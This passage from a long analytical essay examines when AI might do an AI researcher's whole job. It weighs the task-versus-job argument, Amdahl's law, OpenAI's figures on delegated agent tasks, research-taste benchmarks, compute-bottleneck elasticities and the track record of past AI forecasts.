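Unlike the AAAI chapters, this argument does not depend on any particular weakness of current models, so a better model can't refute it by gaining one more ability. Narayanan's own group found that agents fall short in creativity and judgment when they attempt open-ended research, but he sets that finding aside because new models might soon do better. But the argument is hard to test, because whenever AI takes over a piece of interstitial work, someone can reply that the piece must have been specifiable all along. To make a prediction, a sceptic would have to list the interstitial tasks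 in advance.

The argument also confuses whether AI can do a researcher's job with whether people will let it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic: Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer's decision might require knowledge that Claude lacks, or the company might want a person to be responsible. Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it helps people stay in control of AI, but that is only a reason to expect AI to be adopted late, not evidence that it can't do the job.

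Narayanan and Kapoor's broader position is mostly about AI's effects on society. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit society's transformation more than AI's capabilities do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) told researchers that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put them all out of work, though their jobs would change radically. These views don't amount to a forecast of 2060, because someone could accept all of them and still think that AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job in the 2030s.

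### When the remaining fifth becomes most of the job

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours. It goes 3.6 times faster, and the unchanged 20 hours now make up 71% of the job. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the speed-up for the whole is

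1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Making AI even faster would help little, because the project would go only five times faster even if the 80 hours took no time. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its own researchers' effort.

The obvious objection is that the remaining 20% won't stay at 20%. As models improve, they take over some of that work too:

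| Share of work AI speeds up | Whole speeds up by, if AI is ten times faster | Unchanged work as share of new job | Whole speeds up by, if AI's share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 71% | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 53% | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 34% | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 9% | 100 |

If AI does its share of research very fast, halving the human share doubles the speed of research. Going from 95% to 99% automation makes research five times faster, the same gain as automating the first 80%. So Narayanan's expectation that nothing dramatic will happen as task automation nears 100% is right only if the work between tasks is, and remains, a sizeable part of research.

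The human share can also grow, because someone has to check what the agents produce. If checking added 10 hours to the 28-hour project, the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematics results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

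One small experiment measured how quickly the human part of the work shrinks as models improve. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. They randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If each improvement of this size cut the human hours by the same 45%, the 20 hours in the example would fall to about one hour after five improvements. But the participants were given a fixed problem with an obvious measure of success, so the pilot can't be used to estimate how quickly the work of choosing problems will shrink.

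Two other figures suggest how much AI now speeds up research. When OpenAI surveyed 101 of its people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, that answer implies that the agents multiply output per person by about 1.7. METR also assessed Anthropic and, according to The Rundown AI, found that its models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but the assessment was not a controlled experiment.

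Doing half the work ten times faster would make the whole job about 1.8 times faster, so both figures are consistent with a job in which a large part remains slow. Both are still large gains for a technology that is changing so quickly.

### The jobs that researchers expected to go last

Some respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey evidently shared the intuition that research will outlast other work. Grace and colleagues asked the 774 people who received the questions about occupations to name an existing one that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. The team sorted the written answers into the job families of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The five most common were:

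| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 91 |
| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 77 |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 39 |

The computer and mathematical family in the top line includes AI researchers, but also programmers, statisticians and mathematicians, so the count doesn't show how many people named their own job. Only 91 of the 774 respondents (12%) gave an answer in that family. Adding the sciences brings the share to 22%, and the rest named something else or wrote nothing. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, since respondents had just considered when AI could do an AI researcher's job.

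The answers could reflect insight, because researchers know from experience how much of their work never appears in a task description. They could also reflect vanity, since most people like to think their own work takes something special. Two other results count against simple vanity. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half of various inputs, respondents put researcher effort among the inputs that mattered least. Grace and colleagues also report, in the journal version, that respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected the AI researcher's job to be automated earlier than respondents in 2016 did, but expected later dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople. Respondents determined to protect their own profession would be unlikely to answer this way.

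A third explanation, which doesn't require vanity, is that researchers see the interstitial tasks of their own job but not those of other jobs. An AI researcher knows how often an exciting result turns out to be a bug, but may picture surgery as cutting and stitching, where a surgeon would think of the patients it was better not to operate on. The researcher's insight into research can therefore be real while the comparison with surgery is worthless. Asking surgeons and managers the same question would help. If each group expected its own work to be automated last, the survey's answers would be evidence of familiarity or attachment, not of anything special about research.

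The record on mathematics is a reason to be cautious about these intuitions. Respondents gave even odds that AI could solve a famous open problem by 2050. The political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) observe in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that by late 2026 AI was solving extremely complex unsolved problems "at a remarkable clip". A defender of the task-versus-job argument can reply that solving a problem is a task, and that a mathematician's job includes deciding which problems deserve attention. That reply is fair, but it counts much of what people admire in mathematicians as tasks that AI can already do.

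### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents finish the work that researchers give them without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Delegated work | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
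| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code for running and serving models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

These figures are percentages of delegated tasks only. If a researcher spends the morning deciding what to try and the afternoon handing the pieces to agents, the table includes only the afternoon's work. The figures could therefore reach 100% without AI choosing any research questions, which is what Narayanan predicts.

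OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and understates it if they began delegating more ambitious tasks. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, which favours the second possibility, although they may also have become better at choosing tasks.

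In the same September report, which covers earlier months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of even the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Someone noticed that the agent was going wrong, or knew something it needed, and told it. These interventions are a good example of interstitial work because nobody can schedule them.

The gap between 79% and 25% doesn't fit the usual picture, in which AI masters execution before judgment. Monitoring a training run requires noticing that something looks wrong, while writing code to serve a model is closer to plain engineering. Monitoring may be easier because known faults leave recognizable signs in the numbers. Suspecting a result that looks excellent takes a different kind of alertness. Noticing errors therefore involves more than one skill, and sceptics can't assume that AI lacks all of them.

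Other informal work is disappearing too. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with experiments that had gone wrong. Colleagues report that agents excel at this kind of troubleshooting, and attendance declined during 2026. One team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. AI seems to have taken over much of this informal help, which few people would have listed as a research task.

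People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These are a few people's impressions, and helping to generate an insight doesn't require recognizing its importance. But the interviews suggest that AI contributed more to the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra than to those behind GPT-6 Astra.

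### Papers that look finished

Writing a whole paper tests more of a researcher's job than a four-hour task does, because a mistake in the idea or the experiment carries through to the conclusion. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* showed that one AI-written manuscript could pass the first round of review at a workshop, but how much that tells us about the manuscript's quality depends on how good the reviewing was.

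*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) uses its ResearchArena to take agents through having an idea, planning and running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The study assessed the papers with an automated reviewer and with a form of peer review that also considers the artifacts behind a paper. The automated reviewer was untrustworthy on its own, and the peer review revealed three ways in which the research failed. The study also concludes that a shortage of computing power was not what held the agents back.

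Kirgis and colleagues also chose not to rely on blind peer review when they assessed whether agents can do open-ended AI research, partly because they think peer review in AI works poorly. They concluded that agents can't yet do such research.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar problem in scientific programming projects where people set the goals, success criteria and validation methods, and agents wrote the code. For example, before asking GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from short fragments, a researcher built a test with separate training and validation data. The faults in these projects included calculations that used more computing power than necessary and a wrongly scaled correction factor, and plausible test results were not enough to show that the code was right.

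These studies support the claim that someone must notice when a finished-looking result is wrong, but they do not show that it has to be a human. The same Decoder article gives a reason not to assume so. An attempt to port another program, MHCflurry, to a new framework failed in early 2025, and its developer now blames the models of the time. Newer models handled much of this kind of work on their own.

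### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Researchers call the ability to decide what is worth doing "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. The model being tested describes experiments but never writes code. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements them and reports back, so a model can't do well just by programming well. The eight tasks include choosing data for pre-training, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

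Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, which means that recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones. The leading models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

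In 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have expected people to keep designing the next experiment, but on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks a model now does this better than the experts. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the argument that doing research tasks is not doing a researcher's job. The sceptic can reply that Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, which much of a researcher's work lacks.

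Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which people felt confident, and estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance could shift that result by ten percentage points either way, so the model did clearly worse than people and perhaps only slightly better than guessing. The test assumes that the human majority is right, so a model would lose marks for preferring a good but unfashionable proposal.

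Hall and Myers found a similar split in their own field, political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political economy is not AI research, but the result matters because it separates the same two abilities in another discipline, with a different standard of comparison.

Choosing questions is the best current candidate for the part of the job that people keep. But Owen's interviewees said that planning, though vital, takes up little of a researcher's time. If choosing questions took 2% of the hours and AI did everything else instantly, research could go fifty times faster with people still choosing every question. AI would then not be doing the whole of a researcher's job, but AI research would still have changed enormously.

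People might be unable to keep up. A researcher who now chooses two directions a year would have to choose a hundred, with less time to learn from each. A company could respond by letting agents choose some of the questions, even if they chose worse than people, because a wasted project would cost much less than before. The saving would depend on how much computing power the project needed, since a bad experiment uses as many chips as a good one.

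## The argument that computing power and experiments set the pace

Testing an idea in AI takes chips, electricity, data and money, and extra researchers supply none of them. Some people therefore argue that automating AI research would change less than it seems. A company that replaced a thousand researchers with a million AI agents would have far more ideas to test, but only the same computers to test them on.

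This argument may be a good reason to think that AI progress won't speed up much once AI does the research, but it is a much weaker reason to think that AI will take a long time to become able to do it. If an experiment takes three weeks on a thousand chips, human researchers have to wait three weeks too, and the wait has no bearing on whether an AI system could have designed the experiment.

### A million researchers and the same chips

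Take a formula in which K is computing power, L is research labour and output is the speed of AI progress:

output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L are both 1 today, output is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. An infinite number of brilliant researchers would therefore only double the speed of progress. Similarly, if people still did a fifth of the work on a project, infinitely fast AI could make it only five times faster. Doubling the number of chips would raise the limit on output from 2 to 4.

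The ceiling exists because this formula gives labour little power to replace computing power. Real researchers can replace some of it. They can think harder about which experiment to run, try an idea on a small model first, stop a failing run early or rewrite code so that it needs fewer chips. Economists express how easily one input replaces another as an elasticity of substitution, written σ. At zero the inputs are like left and right shoes, and spare ones of either kind are useless. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The usual general formula is

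output = (0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1 and gives the first formula. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of K times L. With K fixed, output then has no ceiling as labour grows, but making progress ten times faster takes a hundred times the labour.

The table below holds computing power fixed at 1. The column for 900 times the labour matches the scenario in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, whose interviewers asked five company researchers to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

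| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 300 | no ceiling |

The five researchers thought computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that so much extra labour could still produce significantly more insights. Their view is consistent with several rows of the table. The elasticity makes only a modest difference when AI multiplies research labour by ten, but an enormous one when it does so by hundreds.

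### Figures borrowed from factories

People making this argument have no figure for AI research, so they have borrowed one from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an example from Epoch AI, which cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. That figure would limit AI research to about six times its current speed. Estimates from across the economy imply limits from about 2 to 100 times the current speed.

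Forethought thinks the true ceiling is probably higher than most of these figures suggest. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also cover factories that added workers, not ones that replaced them with more capable workers. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one. Their median guess was six times faster. If the ceiling were 2, better researchers could at most double the pace. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they show that some people in the field expect a much higher ceiling than 2.

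Forethought still takes the bottleneck seriously. It gives only a 10–40% chance that, despite limits on computing power, better software could improve AI in under a year as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power would.

### Counting chips or counting experiments

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity for AI companies directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each company's computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. The elasticity is above 1 if a 1% rise in that relative price goes with a rise of more than 1% in computing power per employee.

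They found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can readily replace computing power. But a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow along with the largest models. To allow for this, they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

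The same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing falls by 90% while a useful experiment comes to need a hundred times as much computing. Each experiment then costs ten times as much, even though computing is cheaper. If companies respond by spending a larger share of their research budgets on computing, they may be taking advantage of the lower price or paying more for something they can't do without.

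The data are too poor to show which. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they applied a single ratio to every company and year, taken from a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments "could be badly wrong" as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for the same company and year, with 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

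The estimate based on raw computing power is shaky too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They call their results qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is on the other side of the line that separates a ceiling from no ceiling. (In the formula above, that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's speed, so it might not matter for a long while.)

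A key point of dispute, according to Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is whether improvements discovered on small models also work on large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. A million agents with small computers would struggle to find such changes. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and might learn to do it better.

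Forethought has a good reply to the claim that frontier experiments are indispensable. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. Yet software progress doesn't seem to have slowed. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which nothing could have made up for the lost experiments, but weaker evidence against 0.7, since the number of researchers was growing at the same time.

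To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the existing estimates inconclusive, propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

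### A speed-up that fades

Even without a ceiling, faster progress may not sustain itself, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists summarise this with a number *r*, where doubling research effort multiplies the quality of software by 2^r. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up research enough for the next to come sooner, so progress keeps accelerating, but if *r* is below 1, the acceleration fades.

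Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, and got central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. These figures suggest acceleration if AI agents could supply all research effort, but Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of it. If the elasticity is 1, adding labour alone has only a third of the effect, which lowers even the 1.9 estimate to about 0.6. So even if labour can replace computing power without limit, adding labour alone may not produce an explosion.

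Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise companies' research effort by 15%. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That figure is probably too high, but even if it is right, the gain since February 2025 comes to only about 9% per point. The gain per point seems to be rising, however, so Cunningham's team doesn't rule out acceleration in the near future.

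The newest estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), distinguishes automating research from accelerating progress. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions about recent trends, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI took over research tasks quickly enough but did not become efficient enough to keep progress accelerating. The simulations leave out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would presumably lower the 49%.

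Training time can also limit progress. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and adding researchers doesn't make the chips run faster. Companies can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, but Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much progress that would bring.

### What the surveyed researchers believed

In the 2023 Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues asked how AI progress over the previous decade would have differed if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least.

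This result is weaker support for the computing argument than it seems, because respondents were asked to imagine a larger change in computing than in researcher effort. For computing, they had to imagine that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price had really fallen to a hundredth, for example, they had to imagine that it had fallen only to a tenth, which would make computing ten times as expensive. For researcher effort, they had to imagine only half as much. This difference makes it unsurprising that they ranked computing first.

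Grace and colleagues also received suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, and think some people misunderstood the question. They read the results as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress, since respondents thought every input had contributed substantially. An input can also matter a great deal without being irreplaceable. In the formula with a ceiling of 2, halving either input reduces output by a third.

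A separate group of 299 respondents read a short argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. They then said how likely it was that the argument was broadly correct. AI Impacts gives the full results:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
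| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even chance", although more people thought the argument unlikely (47%) than likely (29%). Another group estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived. Their median estimate was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. A third group gave a median chance of 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty.

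These answers can't explain the late dates, because respondents had to suppose for every question that the automation had already happened. The answers also don't show that doubters were thinking of chips, since the first two questions were about technology in general and a respondent might have had clinical trials or factory construction in mind.

The history of the answers is more informative. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers brought the date forward by 14 years without changing their minds about what would happen afterwards, which suggests that the two beliefs have largely separate grounds. (20% is also a convenient round number, so small changes of mind may not show up.)

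### How a shortage of chips could delay automation

Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent academics as well as company researchers, call the evidence on a computing bottleneck "mixed". They still expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.

AI agents also need chips to run on, but this is unlikely to delay automation by much. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. If an automated researcher used between 50,000 and 5 million tokens for a day's work, OpenAI could run between 2 million and 200 million of them. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power as current ones, but even if they needed many times more, OpenAI could still run a large number of them.

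Some forecasts that AI research will soon be automated assume that AI will speed up its own development before it can do the whole job. Someone who accepts the computing argument should remove that speedup. Removing it doesn't change the extrapolations that have AI completing months-long research projects in about 2028, because they assume only that the existing trend continues.

If a shortage stopped computing power from growing, the length of task AI can complete would grow more slowly. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of this growth and increasing computing power for the rest. If computing power had stopped growing in March 2026, when Claude could complete twelve-hour tasks, software improvements alone would double the length about every nine months, instead of every four. AI would then reach three-month projects in early 2030, or around the start of 2032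 if software accounts for only 31% of the growth, the bottom of Tadepalli's range. The delay could be longer, since software might improve more slowly without ever-larger experiments, but a complete halt is also a very harsh assumption.

Data might run short before chips do. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. A data shortage is less of a problem for AI research than for fields such as biology, because agents can learn from experiments they run in software.

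The best argument for a date like 2060 is that spending on computing power and experiments can't keep growing at its current pace. An industry that took up 1% of the economy and tripled its spending every year would need the whole economy in just over four years, so spending has to level off at some point. Political resistance could make that happen sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI still can't do a researcher's job when spending levels off, the remaining progress could take decades. But this conclusion depends mostly on AI falling short, and people who rely on that need a separate reason to expect it, such as a missing ability that present methods can't supply.

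Few academics seem to use the computing argument to support a late date for automation. The economists who have studied it most closely mainly ask what would happen after automation. The AI100 panel did not infer slow progress from the shortages it described. Academics interviewed by Field and colleagues were more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers were. But one professor expected that once AI could run whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process. The closest to an exception is Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia and one of Cunningham's co-authors, whose forthcoming paper is called *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*.

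## Caution drawn from the history of AI forecasts

A person can expect AI researchers to keep their jobs for decades without naming a missing ability or a shortage of chips, simply because earlier forecasts about AI came to nothing. Set out in steps, this base-rate caution is the following argument:

1. Most past forecasts of human-level AI were too early.
2. The forecast that AI will soon do a researcher's whole job is of the same kind.
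3. So that forecast is probably too early as well.

### What the early forecasters said

The claim that past AI forecasts were too optimistic is so familiar that people seldom check it. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read the original sources and found that some forecasts deserve this reputation. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would design better machines and transform science by 1978. By 1970 Good had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines.

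Other famous examples of failed forecasts are weaker evidence than they sound. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep doing rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained at least one clear error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

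A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, described in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, gives a better idea of what the field believed about human-level machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. It had not arrived by 2022, so a majority, about 59%, predicted it too early. However, AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* fairly remarks that the group doesn't seem especially optimistic.

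Past forecasts of human-level AI cannot show whether AI researchers tend to predict advances too early or too late. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and none can yet be shown to have been too late. To find out, we have to look at smaller milestones, some of which AI has already reached.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares some of these milestones with the dates experts had predicted. AI wrote simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and gave good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2022, four years earlier than forecast. It beat experts at easily searchable factual questions in 2022, a year later than forecast. The experts had expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but none had done so when Asterisk published its table. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports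 that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that recent forecasts tended to predict progress too late in language and code, which are most of what a language-model researcher works with.

Many older AI forecasts are too imprecise to score, a problem that *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found is often true of long-range forecasts. In 1957, for example, Simon expected machines to match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". The forecasts are also less independent than their number suggests. About 70% of those in one collection that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by the same person in 2011 and 2012.

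### A norm against speculation

The early failures made AI researchers more cautious. Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the mid-1970s most had begun to guard against optimistic predictions, though historians disagree about when the first "AI winter" (a period when funding dries up after a wave of hype) occurred. Some put it around 1973, when American defence funding fell and a critical report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Another history describes 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

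Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI's 2025 report, describe a resulting norm against speculation. Other computer scientists often viewed AI with scepticism, and even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". The AI community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took up that speculation instead. Conitzer and Russell add that a good number of leading academics have recently broken this norm, for instance by signing the 2023 letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments.

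Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. He writes that every hype bubble eventually bursts, and that hype does harm while it lasts. For example, social scientists looked for new occupations for truck drivers whom self-driving trucks were expected to displace soon, but the trucks did not arrive on time.

In the chapter's survey, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. That figure does not measure how many thought the mismatch was harmful. A separate question asked in what way the mismatch was hindering research, which assumed that it was. On that question, 90% chose some kind of harm, and most of them (74% of the total) said that hype was driving the direction of research. Only 36% of AAAI's respondents answered this set of questions. None of the answers is a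 forecast, since someone can think that the public overrates today's chatbots and still expect AI to do research by 2030.

UMBC announced an AAAI webinar in which Brooks and three other researchers would discuss how 70 years of AI hype cycles have followed "predictable patterns".

A norm like this affects what researchers feel comfortable saying, but it isn't evidence about when AI research will be automated. People can also have other motives for following it. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como, where ten machine intelligence researchers predicted risks from their work but said it was "too early" to speculate about the effects on society. Powell argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to funding.

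The norm of caution can also mislead people. By 2025, companies were guiding AI systems with plain English instructions to answer as a peaceful, ethical and wise person might. Conitzer and Russell recall that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea.

### Brooks keeps score

Caution of this kind would be worth more if people recorded predictions and checked them. Most of those who answered AAAI's questions on hype wanted a public repository for the purpose. (The report gives 59% in favor, but the two figures that make up this total, 40% and 29%, add up to 69%.)

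Brooks has kept a personal record of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight since 1 January 2018, and has promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". For example, some people took offence in 2018 at the prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, but electric cars made up under 8.5% of sales in 2025. Later in 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks scored seven more predictions ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open. Brooks scored six as correct and one as too optimistic, the prediction that tourists would be making more than one suborbital flight a week by 2026.

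This is an impressive record, and most forecasters never put their predictions to a similar test. But most of the predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they come true if it happens late or never. Brooks expects to count two predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong" in the 2030s while calling them wildly optimistic. Brooks also has to decide what counts as the predicted event, and relaxed the definition of fully driverless taxis to include cars that get remote human help, which made that prediction easier to refute. However, a category called "hemming and hawing" covers cases where something seems to have arrived early but is not quite what its makers promised.

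The larger difficulty is that cars, robots and rockets have to work in the physical world, while most AI research happens on computers. Only a few of the predictions are about software. Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from papers already published. Large language models fit, though Brooks admits to having had no idea what the next big thing would be. Brooks also expected conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025 and now calls that too optimistic. Neither the 2018 list nor the five new predictions for the decade to 2036 mention AI doing AI research.

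In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks generalizes from this experience that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, a reply evidently written by Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake".

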